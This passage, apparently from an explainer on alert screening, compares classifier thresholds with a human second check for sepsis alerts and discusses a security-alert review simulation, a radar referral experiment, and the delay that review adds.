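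| Arrangement | True alerts passed on | False alarms passed on | Precision | Time spent on second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold, no second check | 160 | 1,209 | 12% | None |
| Stricter threshold, no second check | 114 | 334 | 25% | None |
| Second check, Johns Hopkins rates | 114 | 302 | 27% | 114 hours |
| Second check, Aljumaily and colleagues' rates | 144 | 60 | 71% | 114 hours |

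At the Johns Hopkins rates, the second check more than doubles precision, but a stricter threshold that kept the same number of true alerts would do nearly as well without the 114 hours of checking. The check would remove only about 32 more false alarms than the stricter threshold. A check helps much more if it uses information the classifier lacks, such as details from a phone call to the ward. Dedicated nurses might also do better than the Johns Hopkins clinicians, who were not remote screeners.

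The calculation also assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the classifier's. If both use the same misleading laboratory results, the checker will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes, as in Sorkin and Woods's analysis, and the second check will achieve less than the table shows.

Aljumaily and colleagues ran a simulation with their assumed rates to find how many alerts a security team should review when attacks make up 2% of cases. When analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, the overall system detected 97.1% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 12.6%. When they reviewed every alert, detection fell to 88.5% and the false positive rate to 0.7%. In 10,000 cases, 200 of them attacks, full review would miss about 17 more attacks than 12% review but avoid about 1,170 false alarms, or 68 for each additional attack missed.

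They conclude that reviewing every alert does not give the best detection. This follows from their assumption that the system acts automatically on any alert nobody reviews, so an analyst can cancel correct responses but never add any. In a hospital, an alert that nobody reviews usually leads to no treatment, so more review would help more patients. They also invented the detectors and the analyst's accuracy, and their analyst picks alerts at random instead of starting with the highest scores.

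Choosing which cases to send to a person can also improve the result. In an experiment with a simulated radar screen, participants classified targets under time pressure and sometimes made mistakes. People and automation together did better when the system used the data on each target to decide which ones to refer than when it relied only on general estimates of human and machine accuracy.

A second check also takes time, which matters for a condition like sepsis. If remote nurses need 20 minutes to reach an alert, true alerts are delayed as well as false ones. The remote nurses still receive all the original alerts, only 12% of which are true in the example, so they could become less responsive themselves. But reviewing alerts is their main job, so false alarms don't pull them away from a patient. The hospital can also match their number to the expected load, which is much harder with ward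 nurses.
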